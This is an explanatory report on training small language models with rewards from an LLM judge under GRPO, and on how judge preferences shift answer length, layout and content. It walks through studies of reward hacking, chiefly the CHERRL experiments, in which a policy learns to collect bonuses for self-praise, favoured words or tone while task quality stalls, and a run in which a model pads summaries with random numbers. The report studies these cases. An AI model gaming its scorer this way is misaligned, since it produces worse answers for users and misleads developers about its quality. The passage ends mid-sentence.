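# Training small language models with rewards from an LLM judge: effects on the length, layout and content of answers

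## What a judge reward is, and what counts as the form of an answer

A language model continues text by computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picking a token, and repeating. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine those probabilities. In this report, a small language model has up to about 8 billion parameters; the best-known commercial models have far more. One way to improve a small model is to let it answer questions, have a larger model grade the answers, and adjust the small model so that answers like the well-graded ones become more likely. The larger model is the LLM (large language model) judge, and the number computed from its verdict is the judge reward.

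A single grade reflects whether an answer is true and useful, but also how long it is and whether it uses bullet points. Training can therefore raise the grades by changing how answers look, without making them better.

Judge rewards come late in a model's training. The model is first pre-trained on a huge body of web text, which it learns to imitate. At this stage it may well follow a question with another question, since the web also contains lists of questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next, in which developers train the model to reproduce good answers to a set of prompts. Murphy (2025), in the book-length overview *Reinforcement Learning*, notes that enough good demonstrations are very hard to collect, and presents reinforcement learning as an alternative. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, writes its own answers. A reward function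 gives each answer a number, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make answers that score highly more likely. One of Murphy's reasons for favouring this method is that people often find it easier to say which of two answers they prefer than to write a good one.

### One training step

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, on questions in medicine and science. At each training step, the model answered a prompt 16 times. Because the model picks tokens partly by chance, the answers differed in wording and length, and sometimes in what they claimed. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, graded each answer. In the simplest version of the experiment, it gave a mark from 1 to 10, rescaled to between 0 and 1.

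For the update, the last part of the step, Gunjal and colleagues used GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which compares each answer's reward with the average for its group. Suppose the 16 marks average 6. The update makes an answer marked 8 somewhat more probable and an answer marked 4 somewhat less probable, while an answer marked 6 contributes nothing. If all 16 answers get a 6, the judge's marks don't change the model. After the update, the program repeats the procedure with other prompts.

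This kind of training can only shift probability among answers that the policy already produces occasionally, because the judge never supplies a better answer. If a few of the 16 answers happen to use headings and the judge scores those higher, headings become more common.

### Length, layout and content

Consider the question of the temperature at which water boils at sea level. A model might answer it in any of these ways.

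| Answer | Text | Difference from the bare answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bare | "100 °C." | |
| Formatted | A heading, "Boiling point of water", above two bullets: "Temperature: 100 °C" and "Condition: sea level" | New layout and a few more words; same claim |
| Longer, with an error | "Water boils at 100 °C at sea level. On a high mountain, where the air is thinner, it boils at a higher temperature." | More words, plain layout, one extra claim, which is false |

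Output form is the length, layout and style of an answer. Content is what the answer asserts. A judge has a form bias if it scores an answer higher for its form when the content is unchanged. The bare answer and the formatted one have the same content, so a judge that marks the formatted one higher has this bias. The longer answer is the worst of the three for anyone who believes it, because it is wrong about boiling on a mountain, where water boils at a lower temperature. But it looks more informative, and a judge that misses the error may well give it the top mark. A policy trained on such marks would drift towards longer answers with more mistakes.

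Even in this toy case the categories overlap slightly, because adding headings also adds words. Form and content are harder still to separate when the extra sentence is true. If an answer also says that water boils at a *lower* temperature on a mountain, and explains why, it is longer and makes more claims. The addition helps a hiker who plans to cook pasta at 3,000 metres but is unnecessary reading for someone filling in a quiz. A judge that prefers the explained answer is not obviously biased, and counting the answer's words cannot show whether it is.

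Researchers can get round this by holding one side fixed. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) collected three answers to each of a set of grade-school mathematics problems: a correct one averaging 171 words, a wrong one averaging 184, and a correct one that a language model had padded to an average of 477. Under their standard, a scorer may favour longer or shorter answers, but it should pick the correct answer over the wrong one equally often whether the correct one is short or padded. This works well when a problem has one right number. For advice on a sprained ankle, someone first has to decide which of the added sentences count as content, and sensible people could disagree.

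### Why developers train small models this way

Some tasks need no judge because a program can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known result, or run generated code against tests, and reward whatever passes. Most requests to an assistant cannot be checked this way, such as those for a summary, a reply to a complaint, or an explanation of a medical test result. Gunjal and colleagues used a judge because good reasoning in fields like medicine depends on several qualities at once, and often there is no single correct answer to compare with.

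A large model can grade such answers, and anyone training a small model can get access to one. Some companies sell access through an API (an interface through which one program sends text to another), usually for a fee per token. Others publish a large model's weights (its parameters) so that people can run it on their own machines. Grading can be cheap. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to follow complex instructions, with Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. Using the judge for 50 training steps cost about $12.

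In Rao and Callison-Burch's run, the mean score on 81 validation prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795 after training, while the average answer shortened by a third, from 1,097 tokens to 733. Answers improved most on criteria about style, phrasing and format, and still failed some criteria about facts and content. The gain in score is uncertain because they used the same 81 prompts to pick the best of ten saved versions of the model. When they generated fresh answers and gave them to a second judge, the gain shrank to 0.023, which chance could easily produce.

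### From human preferences to rubrics

The judge took over a job that people used to do. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, set out a recipe in three steps: SFT, then a reward model, then reinforcement learning against that reward model. A reward model is a separate network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. It learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which a person has picked the better one. The standard training rule, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ for prompt $x$ with probability

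$$P(y_1 > y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{R(x,y_1)}}{e^{R(x,y_1)} + e^{R(x,y_2)}}$$

where $R$ is the reward model's number. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts $R$ until the choices that people actually made come out as probable as possible. Nothing in the formula records *why* they chose as they did. If people tended to pick the longer answer, for good reasons or bad, then a reward model that mostly tracks length will fit their choices fairly well.

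Human labellers preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model trained with this recipe to answers from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

It also used human labels, typically tens of thousands of them. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced the labels for harmlessness with a language model's choices. The team, at the AI company Anthropic, wrote about ten principles in ordinary language. A model produced two answers to a prompt designed to elicit harmful behaviour, and a language model was then asked, in a multiple-choice question, which answer was better according to one of the principles. The team trained a preference model (another name for a reward model) on these choices and on human labels for helpfulness. The preference model supplied the reward, so the language model's choices affected the policy only indirectly. Murphy also describes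 a method in which the language model gives the reward directly, which is how a judge reward works.

A constitution, as Anthropic called its set of principles, applies to every prompt. Gunjal and colleagues instead gave their judge a separate rubric for each prompt, a list of 7 to 20 weighted criteria that a strong model had drafted with access to a reference answer (a known good answer). Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, treat constitutions and rubrics as the same kind of object, except that a constitution is written before anybody has seen the prompt and a rubric is written for that prompt. A rubric for the boiling-point question might put most of its weight on stating 100 °C and the rest on making no false claim, in which case headings would earn nothing. But a rubric can also reward form explicitly, through a criterion such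 as "is clearly organised", and Gunjal and colleagues list style among the things a good rubric should cover.

On HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, their best rubric-trained policy scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a policy trained on plain 1-to-10 marks. GPT-4o-mini graded both the training answers and this test, so some of the gain may come from a closer fit to that judge. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test where a judge's preferences can have little effect on the score, the advantage was up to 7%. A single generic checklist for all prompts did worse than the prompt-specific rubrics.

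### A reward for length alone

The best-known warning about form dates from the period of human-preference reward models. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, took versions of Llama-7B that had already been through SFT and trained them further in three settings: general questions answered from the web (WebGPT), technical questions from StackExchange (Stack), and dialogues with machine-made preference labels (RLCD). They first did this in the ordinary way, with a learned reward model and PPO (proximal policy optimization, the algorithm from which GRPO descends). Then they discarded the reward model and put a measure of length in its place:

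$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The reward depends only on the answer's length. It is 1 when the answer is exactly $L$ tokens long and falls as the answer gets shorter or longer. $L$ is 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. A further comparison uses the longest of eight answers sampled from the SFT model. The table gives each method's win rate against the SFT model, with the average answer length in tokens in brackets.

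| Setting | SFT length | Learned reward | Length-only reward | Longest of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 58% (230) | 56% (118) | 48% (141) |
| Stack | 203 | 58% (257) | 59% (252) | 57% (249) |
| RLCD | 59 | 63% (94) | 64% (98) | 52% (117) |

On this measure, the learned reward models did no better than length alone. A second analysis also suggests that much of the rise in reward came from length. Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and measured how much the learned reward had risen within a band, where length could hardly matter. The rise within bands accounted for 2% of the total rise on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

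It would be a mistake, I think most readers of the table would agree, to conclude that the evaluator was only counting words.

The longest-of-eight answers on WebGPT and RLCD were longer than those from the length-only reward, but they won far less often. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of the starting model. Padding by repetition incurs a large penalty, so the policy may have reached the target length by writing more descriptive answers, which would mean that a reward based only on length can also change content. Without the penalty, the length-only win rates fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD, but only from 59% to 58% on Stack.

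The win rates came from AlpacaFarm, which simulates annotators using OpenAI's models, and Singhal and colleagues warn that these simulated annotators may favour longer answers too. They also acknowledge that an answer may be longer because it is more informative. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) calls their study the cleanest precedent for a quality gain that turns out to be mostly an increase in length, and adds that all of its evidence comes from chat training.

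Reward models have changed since 2023, though not always for the better. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.533 between answer length and the scores of a standard reward model. The best correction it compares reduced this only to 0.468. Fein and colleagues found length-related bias in all five reward models they tested, but in different directions. An older model did no better than chance at telling correct answers from wrong ones of ordinary length, but often picked the correct answer when that answer was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to counter a preference for verbosity, sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a padded correct one.

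LLM judges can also have a length bias. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes a model far larger than 8 billion parameters that was trained with generative reward models, which are language models that produce an assessment and so work much like a judge. It reports that the team's corrections for length bias, tested before training, frequently failed to prevent it during reinforcement learning. The team therefore monitored length throughout the run and recalibrated the reward model whenever the policy began producing longer answers to gain reward.

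## How a judge's preference for form reaches the model

GRPO converts each of the judge's scores into an advantage, and this conversion can give a slight preference for long answers as much influence over the policy as a large difference in quality.

### From scores to an update

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO as a way to train a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. For a prompt $x$, the policy writes a group of $G$ answers, $y_1$ to $y_G$, and a scorer gives them the rewards $r_1$ to $r_G$. The advantage of answer $y_i$ is

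$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage because the scorer grades the answer as a whole.

Training then adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to increase the objective $J(\theta)$, which averages a term $S_i$ for each answer $y_i$:

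$$S_i=\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{i,t}\Big),\qquad J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{S_1+\dots+S_G}{G}\right]$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\mathbb{E}$ | Average over prompts and over the answers that the policy happens to write |
| $\lvert y_i\rvert$ | Number of tokens in answer $y_i$ |
| $t$ | Position of a token within the answer |
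| $\rho_{i,t}$ | The token's probability under the current policy, divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the answer |
| $\text{clip}$, $\varepsilon$ | Replaces any ratio below $1-\varepsilon$ or above $1+\varepsilon$ with that limit |
| $D_{i,t}$ | The KL term, which equals $u-\log u-1$, where $u$ is the token's probability under the starting model divided by its probability under the current policy |
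| $\beta$ | Weight of the KL penalty |

The update makes the tokens of $y_i$ more probable if $A_i$ is positive and less probable if it is negative. The clip limits how much one batch of answers can change the policy, since raising a well-scored token's probability beyond the limit doesn't increase the objective any further. This matters when developers reuse the same answers for several updates. The DeepSeek team updated the policy only once per batch, so the ratio was still 1 and the clip had no effect. They sampled 64 answers per question and set $\beta$ to 0.04.

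### What a score contains

The objective has no separate place for content and form, only one reward per answer. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split that reward into three parts. With slightly simpler symbols, the judge's score for answer $y_i$ is

$$r_i = q_i + b_i + e_i$$

where $q_i$ is the answer's true quality, $b_i$ is what the judge adds or deducts because of its biases, and $e_i$ is random error. Here the bias of interest is a form bias. In ordinary training the developer sees only the sum. The split is also a simplification: a judge might reward headings only in answers that are already good, and then the parts would not simply add up.

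Subtracting the group's average reward removes any part of the reward that all the answers share. Scoring every answer 0.2 too high therefore has no effect on training, and neither does a preference for headings if every answer in the group has them. Bias affects the policy only when it differs between answers to the same prompt. Random error has less lasting effect than bias because it favors a long answer on one prompt and a short one on the next, so it largely cancels over many prompts, while a preference for length favors longer answers every time.

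### Four equally good answers

Suppose the policy writes four equally good answers to a prompt, and the judge gives the two shorter ones 0.60 each and the two longer ones 0.65 each. The table compares this group with two others, using the population standard deviation as the spread.

| Group | Scores | Mean | Spread | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal quality; the last two are longer | 0.60, 0.60, 0.65, 0.65 | 0.625 | 0.025 | −1, −1, +1, +1 |
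| Two poor answers, two good ones, all the same length | 0.10, 0.10, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.25 | −1, −1, +1, +1 |
| A short and a long poor answer, a short and a long good one | 0.10, 0.15, 0.60, 0.65 | 0.375 | 0.251 | −1.09, −0.90, +0.90, +1.09 |

The top two groups get identical advantages because dividing by the spread discards the size of the differences. A preference for length worth 0.05 therefore produces as strong a signal as a quality difference worth 0.50. In the last group the judge has the same preference for length, but real differences in quality widen the spread, so the long answers lead the short ones by only 0.2 in advantage instead of 2. The division can thus turn a small bias into a strong signal when the answers in a group do not differ in quality.

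*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) proves that adding a constant to all rewards in a group, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged. If a judge gives whole marks from 1 to 10, and seven answers get a 7 and one gets an 8, the answer with the 8 has an advantage of 2.47 and the others −0.35. One correct answer among seven wrong ones would produce the same advantages. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with only two answers per group, the advantages depend only on the sign of the difference between the rewards. A lead of 0.01 therefore has the same effect as a lead of 0.5.

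This was a minor issue for the mathematics problems that GRPO was designed for. According to *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, when a program marks eight answers as 0 or 1, the spread of any group with both marks in it lies between 0.354 and 0.535. Dividing by the spread can therefore change the relative weight of two groups by a factor of at most 1.51. The spread of a judge's scores has no such lower limit, and when the scores are nearly equal, dividing by their spread means dividing by a number close to zero, which gives a large result.

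The four-answer example is extreme because it leaves out random error. If the judge's marks also varied randomly with a standard deviation of 0.1, their spread would widen, and the typical gap in advantage between long and short answers would fall from 2 to about 0.5. That is still more than twice the gap in the mixed-quality group, and the update would be noisier. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower limit on the error in a group's update that is inversely proportional to the variance of the group's rewards, so halving their standard deviation quadruples the limit.

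### Groups whose scores barely differ

A group of answers with identical scores affects the policy only through the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a variant of GRPO for mathematics, reports that prompts on which every answer is correct become more common during training. The variant discards groups in which the answers are all correct or all wrong, and samples other prompts until the batch is full.

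With a judge, a comparable group often still contributes to training. All the answers to an easy prompt may be good, but they are rarely identical, and the judge may score one slightly higher for its bullet points. As the policy improves, more of its groups could resemble the four-answer example. How often this happens in practice is an open question, because counting such groups requires knowing the true quality of the answers.

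Yu (2026), in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, studied the effect in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, where the true quality of an answer is known. A correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one 0, minus a small deduction that grew with length up to 0.3, so the shortest of five wrong answers to the same question scored best. In Yu's example, a group of wrong answers has rewards between −0.30 and −0.05, with a spread of about 0.09. Dividing by that spread gives advantages from about −1.4 to +1.4. Without the division, they would run from about −0.12 to +0.12, compared with about −0.7 to +0.7 for a group with both right and wrong answers.

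The policies learned to end their answers early. After 40 training steps, the 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote answers of roughly 3 to 18 tokens, too short to solve any of the problems. The table shows the share of test problems solved.

| Model and problems | Before training | GRPO | GRPO without division by the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, grade-school problems (GSM8K) | about 0.715 | 0.080 | 0.718 |
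| 7 billion parameters, competition problems (MATH) | about 0.52 | 0.000 | 0.675 |

Only the 0.080 is an average over several runs (four, ranging from 0.000 to 0.247). Still, removing the division also removed the collapse at both scales, which is good evidence that the division helped to cause it. Yu also reversed the deduction in a single run, so that the *longest* wrong answer scored best, and accuracy held at 0.736. Unlike an answer cut to five tokens, a padded answer can still contain the right number. This suggests that a judge that prefers long answers could change the form of the answers without changing their accuracy on a test.

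Discarding groups with nearly identical rewards did not help, because the deduction made rewards differ within almost every group whose answers were all wrong. While training was going well, that filter removed about 2 of the 32 groups in a batch. A filter based only on whether answers were right or wrong removed 16 to 24, and with it the 1.5-billion-parameter model finished at 0.754. But this filter needs a reliable test of correctness, which tasks graded by a judge usually lack.

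### Whether small differences deserve weight

A learned reward model is closer to an LLM judge than Yu's length formula is. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used one to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 user prompts, with eight answers per prompt. They reasoned that dividing by the spread of the rewards helps when rewards are reliable and does harm when they are noisy and close together. Removing the division raised the model's length-controlled win rate (statistically adjusted for answer length) on AlpacaEval, a test with general requests, from 48.7% to 52.6%. The win rate on Arena-Hard's creative-writing prompts rose from 61.1% to 68.1%, though the uncertainty intervals overlap slightly. The division made little difference on mathematics with right-or-wrong rewards, as expected given the narrow limits on their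 spread.

These results are consistent with the argument but don't settle it. Li and colleagues trained only one model per method, and GPT-4o judged both tests. When they also rewarded variety in training, dropping the division improved the AlpacaEval result but slightly lowered the creative-writing result.

Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, discard the sizes of the rewards and keep only the ranking of the answers. The best answer in a group gets an advantage of +2, the worst gets −2, and the rest get evenly spaced values in between, by rank. They do this because reward models learn from comparisons and are therefore better at ranking answers than at measuring how much better one is than another. In tests on Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the method reached higher rewards than GRPO and won most comparisons scored by an LLM judge.

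The disagreement is about whether to trust a scorer's ordering of two answers when their scores are nearly tied. If the better answer usually scores higher, even narrowly, then ranks preserve useful information that would have little effect as a raw score difference. If the answers are equally good and form decides the order, ranks give the form bias full weight, much as dividing by the spread of the scores does. The win rates in *GOPO* alone are not enough to distinguish these cases, because the judge used for evaluation may share some of the reward model's preferences.

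A less drastic option is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* shows that each group then carries weight in proportion to its share of the variance in rewards, so four answers whose rewards differ by 0.05 count for little beside four whose rewards differ by 0.50. None of these choices removes a form bias. Even without division, a preference for long answers pushes the model in the same direction on every prompt, and the effect can add up over enough steps.

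### Averaging over tokens

The factor $1/|y_i|$ in the objective can change answer length even if the judge's scores don't depend on length, because it divides each answer's advantage by its number of tokens. If two below-average answers each have an advantage of −1, and one is 100 tokens long and the other 400, each token of the short answer gets a push of −0.01 and each token of the long one gets only −0.0025. The long answer is therefore discouraged less per token. If both answers are above average, with an advantage of +1, the short one is favoured, because each of its tokens gets +0.01 rather than +0.0025.

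*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) presented this analysis and proposed Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which divides by a constant instead of the answer's length and no longer divides by the spread of the rewards. In its main experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B learned mathematics from right-or-wrong rewards. Answers kept getting longer under GRPO after reward gains slowed. Dr. GRPO stopped that growth, and wrong answers on the test problems were much shorter. Because Dr. GRPO makes both changes at once, the comparison does not show how much of the difference came from token averaging.

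*RL in Name Only?* (2025) provides some separate support. In it, a simpler training method produced longer outputs when it learned from both correct and incorrect answers than when it learned from correct ones alone, as would be expected if the weak penalty on long bad answers caused the extra length.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found that the division by answer length that causes problems in GRPO also appears in the PPO code of five widely used open-source projects, although it is not part of the PPO formula. DAPO instead divides by the total number of tokens, so that every token counts equally, as *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) explains. A 400-token answer then has four times the total influence of a 100-token answer with the same advantage, so length still affects the weighting, but in a different way.

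Token averaging affects more prompts when the rewards come from a judge. If answers to an easy mathematics problem are scored only for correctness, all of them may be correct, and the group then contributes nothing to training. Judge scores usually differ at least a little, so on nearly every prompt some answers fall below the average, and the long ones among them are penalized less per token. A rise in length during training is therefore weak evidence about the judge's preferences unless the developer knows how the software divides the loss.

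### The KL penalty and the token limit

The KL penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* gives the usual reason for keeping it with a learned reward model, which is that the reward model learned from answers like the starting model's, so its scores become less reliable as the policy moves away from them. A program that checks a final number doesn't have this problem, so developers often drop the penalty in mathematics. The argument for a penalty probably applies in part to an LLM judge, which was not fitted to the starting model's answers but can still misjudge text unlike what it usually grades.

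The penalty applies equally to changes in form and content, and for some changes in form it is very small. Suppose the starting model opens 10% of its answers with a heading, the trained policy opens 90% that way, and nothing else changes. The divergence is $0.8 \times \ln 9$, or about 1.76, so with a $\beta$ of 0.04 the penalty is 0.07. If the answers with headings score 0.65 and the others 0.60 in a group of equal quality, their advantages differ by 2. (Token averaging shrinks the penalty and the difference in advantage by the same factor.) A penalty of this size would do little to prevent a habit that depends on one decision at the start of an answer. The penalty is larger for changes that run through the whole text, such as the repetitive padding that Singhal and colleagues discuss.

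The token limit is the length at which the software stops an answer, finished or not. The DeepSeek team and Li and colleagues both set it at 1,024 tokens. The limit caps any drift towards longer answers, and a judge may well mark an answer down for breaking off in mid-sentence, which would push the model somewhat towards shorter ones. DAPO also includes a deduction for overlong answers, one of several kinds of length penalty.

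The token limit can also stop learning. *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO* describes a small experiment that trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts in about 20 characters. A program measured the length, so no judge was involved. The model soon began filling its answers with random numbers up to the limit of 256 tokens. All eight answers in a group then had the same length and the same reward, so every advantage was zero and only the KL penalty still acted on the model. The KL divergence fell back to about 0.05, but the reward stayed flat for the rest of the run.

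### CHERRL: training against a known bias

Natural judges have several biases at once, and nobody can read off the three parts of their scores. Wang and colleagues got round this with CHERRL, a training setup in which they add the bias themselves. The policy is Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO. One copy of Qwen3.5-27B scores each answer against a rubric, on a scale from 0 to 1. Another copy checks only whether the answer has one particular feature, and if so the answer gets a bonus of 0.5:

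$$\text{reward} = \text{rubric score} + 0.5 \times \text{bonus}, \qquad \text{bonus} \in \{0, 1\}$$

Only the total reward affects the policy's training, but the researchers can track the rubric score and the bonus separately. Wang and colleagues tried four features: particular words, a polite or reassuring tone, self-praise, and an explicit three-part format. The favoured words were variations on "empower" for VerInstruct, a set of instructions with checkable requirements, and a closing "feel free" phrase for the clinical conversations in HealthBench. Self-praise was usually a final sentence assuring the user that the answer met the request.

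In six of the eight combinations of dataset and feature (two datasets, four features), the policy learned to collect the bonus while the rubric score levelled off or fell. Wang and colleagues date the onset of hacking to the step at which the average bonus and the share of top-scoring answers with the feature have both passed their thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most frequent onset step. The table gives the full range in brackets.

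| Dataset | Favoured feature | Onset step | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Words | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 |
| HealthBench | Format | No hacking observed | – |
| VerInstruct | Words | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 |
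| VerInstruct | Tone | No hacking observed | – |

The odds ratio measures how strongly the feature is associated with success at the task during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. An answer counts as successful if its rubric score is above 0.5. A ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in successful and unsuccessful answers, and a ratio of 0.5 means the odds of finding it in a successful answer are half the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one. Wang and colleagues conclude that the policy finds a bias later when the feature tends to occur in bad answers.

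The GRPO formula makes this plausible. If self-praise appears mostly in weak answers, an answer with a rubric score of 0.3 and the 0.5 bonus gets a reward of 0.8, the same as a plain answer with a rubric score of 0.8. Self-praise will spread only once good answers contain it often enough. Wang and colleagues suspect that hacking did not occur in the other two settings because polite closings are too rare on VerInstruct, and the rigid format too rare on HealthBench, for the policy to find them in the time available.

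The format on VerInstruct also spread unusually slowly after its onset. In the other five runs, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40% within 100 steps. To find out why, Wang and colleagues asked the untrained Qwen3-4B to produce each feature. It succeeded 66% of the time with the format, against 95% with self-praise, 98.67% with the tone and 100% with the words. According to them, a small model exploits a bias more slowly when it has trouble producing the feature the judge rewards.

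The hacked models did worse at the task than models trained with the rubric score alone. On HealthBench, training without a bonus raised Qwen3-4B's score from 42.8 to 47.4. With a bonus for self-praise, the score fell to 36.1. The bonuses for words and tone gave 44.4 and 43.2 respectively, slightly above the original model's score.

### How much six runs can support

Across the six settings, the rank correlation between odds ratio and onset is −0.83. If the two were unrelated, chance would produce a correlation this strong in the predicted direction about 3% of the time. But much of the correlation comes from the two self-praise runs, which have by far the lowest odds ratios and the latest onsets. Without them, the correlation across the remaining four points is −0.4. Self-praise may also appear late because it is rare at the start, and the odds ratio does not measure how common a feature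 is.

Wang and colleagues repeated two of the settings with smaller and larger bonuses.

| Bonus | HealthBench, words: onset | Odds ratio | VerInstruct, format: onset | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 133 | 0.79 | 316 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 91 | 0.91 | 301 | 0.86 |
| 1.0 | 70 | 0.87 | 262 | 0.95 |

They read these figures as confirming at every bonus size that a lower odds ratio means a later onset. That is hard to accept, because this pattern predicts that the words would take longer than the format at bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, but the format took longer at both. The ratios also vary with the number of steps measured. At a bonus of 0.5, the format's ratio is 0.86 over the first 60 steps but 1.01 over the first 30. The table does support the simpler claim that a larger bonus brings the onset forward.

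Wang and colleagues argue that the format spread slowly because it was difficult to produce. Their explanation rests on a single run at the standard bonus, but the repeats are consistent with it, since the format's share took about 140 steps to climb from 20% to 30% whichever bonus was used. This similar timing would also fit the four-answer example, in which the size of the preference hardly matters once it is divided by the variation in the group's rewards.

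The study gives firmer evidence that a 4-billion-parameter policy can find and exploit a judge's preference within a few hundred steps, and that the delay varies about sevenfold, from step 68 to step 478. A trial run of 100 steps would have missed four of the six cases. The timings may not carry over to ordinary judges, because the bonus of 0.5 is half of the rubric scale and ten times the preference in the four-answer example, and an unmodified judge gives no such bonus for formatting. The "clean" rubric score also only approximates quality. When two of the researchers graded answers from 24 training steps by hand, the judge's scores differed from theirs by 0.095 on average, enough to hide a bias of 0.05.

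## Choosing between supervised fine-tuning and a judge reward

A developer with a collection of good answers can use them for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or train the model with a judge reward instead. SFT teaches the model the form of the examples, whether or not the developer wants it, while a judge reward strengthens whatever form tends to go with high scores among the model's own answers.

### The two objectives

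For a prompt $x$ and an example answer $y^*$, SFT adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to lower the loss

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y^*|} \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$$

where $\pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gives to the example's next token after the prompt and the example's earlier tokens. Every token counts, including the one that ends the answer. Reinforcement learning instead raises the average reward of the policy's own answers $y$:

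$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\right]$$

*How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on how-to tasks, one of which is selling a share in a jointly owned apartment. The fourth of five steps in the reference answer is to wait 30 days so that the co-owners can buy the share first. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a fluent procedure without the wait, and the judge failed it. In supervised fine-tuning, the wait accounts for only a few of the many tokens in the loss, so a model can lower its loss considerably by learning to write short instructions about notaries while still omitting the wait. The judge reward depends on whether the answer includes the wait, and hardly at all on the wording.

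The formulas also lead to different predictions about length and layout. The SFT loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the examples. The model's answers are then about as long as the examples, and if 30% of the examples have headings, about 30% of its answers will too.

For the judge reward, suppose that an update multiplies the probability of each answer by $1 + \eta(r - \bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the average reward and $\eta$ is a small step size. The average length then changes by

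$$\Delta\,\text{length} = \eta\,\text{Cov}(\text{length}, r)$$

If the policy's longer answers tend to score better, the covariance between length and score is positive, and length rises with each update until longer answers stop scoring better or something else, such as a KL penalty or a token limit, restricts it. Likewise, if headings raise the score, the share of answers with headings can grow from 30% towards 100%. Real updates follow this pattern only approximately, because all prompts share the same parameters and GRPO's averaging over tokens has its own effect on length. Unlike a judge reward, SFT can introduce a form of answer that the policy never uses.

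### How2Everything

Chang and colleagues tried both methods on the same kind of task. They used GPT-4.1 to extract 351,000 how-to procedures from 980,000 web pages and rewrite each as a goal, a list of resources and reference steps. They kept 7,000 procedures for testing and 100,000 others for training, balanced across 14 topics, and removed test items that closely resembled training items. The prompt specified an exact number of steps, each a single concise sentence, and included three examples, so the layout could vary little.

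The judge checks each answer for critical failures, meaning omissions, contradictions or vague instructions serious enough to stop someone from reaching the goal. An answer passes if the judge finds none, and a model's score is the percentage of its answers that pass. To avoid paying for GPT 5 every time, Chang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to reproduce GPT 5's verdicts on about 73,000 answers. This smaller judge agreed with the majority verdict of three people on 80.5% of 200 answers, compared with 83.0% for GPT 5.

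SFT made one pass through the 100,000 examples, in batches of 64. The reinforcement learning runs took 1,000 GRPO steps, with eight answers per prompt and four prompts per batch. If each step used one batch, these runs saw only 4,000 prompts. Their reward was the sum of the judge's verdict (0 or 1), a program's check that the steps were correctly numbered and had the requested count (0 or 1), and a length reward that depends on $\ell$, the answer's length divided by the reference's length:

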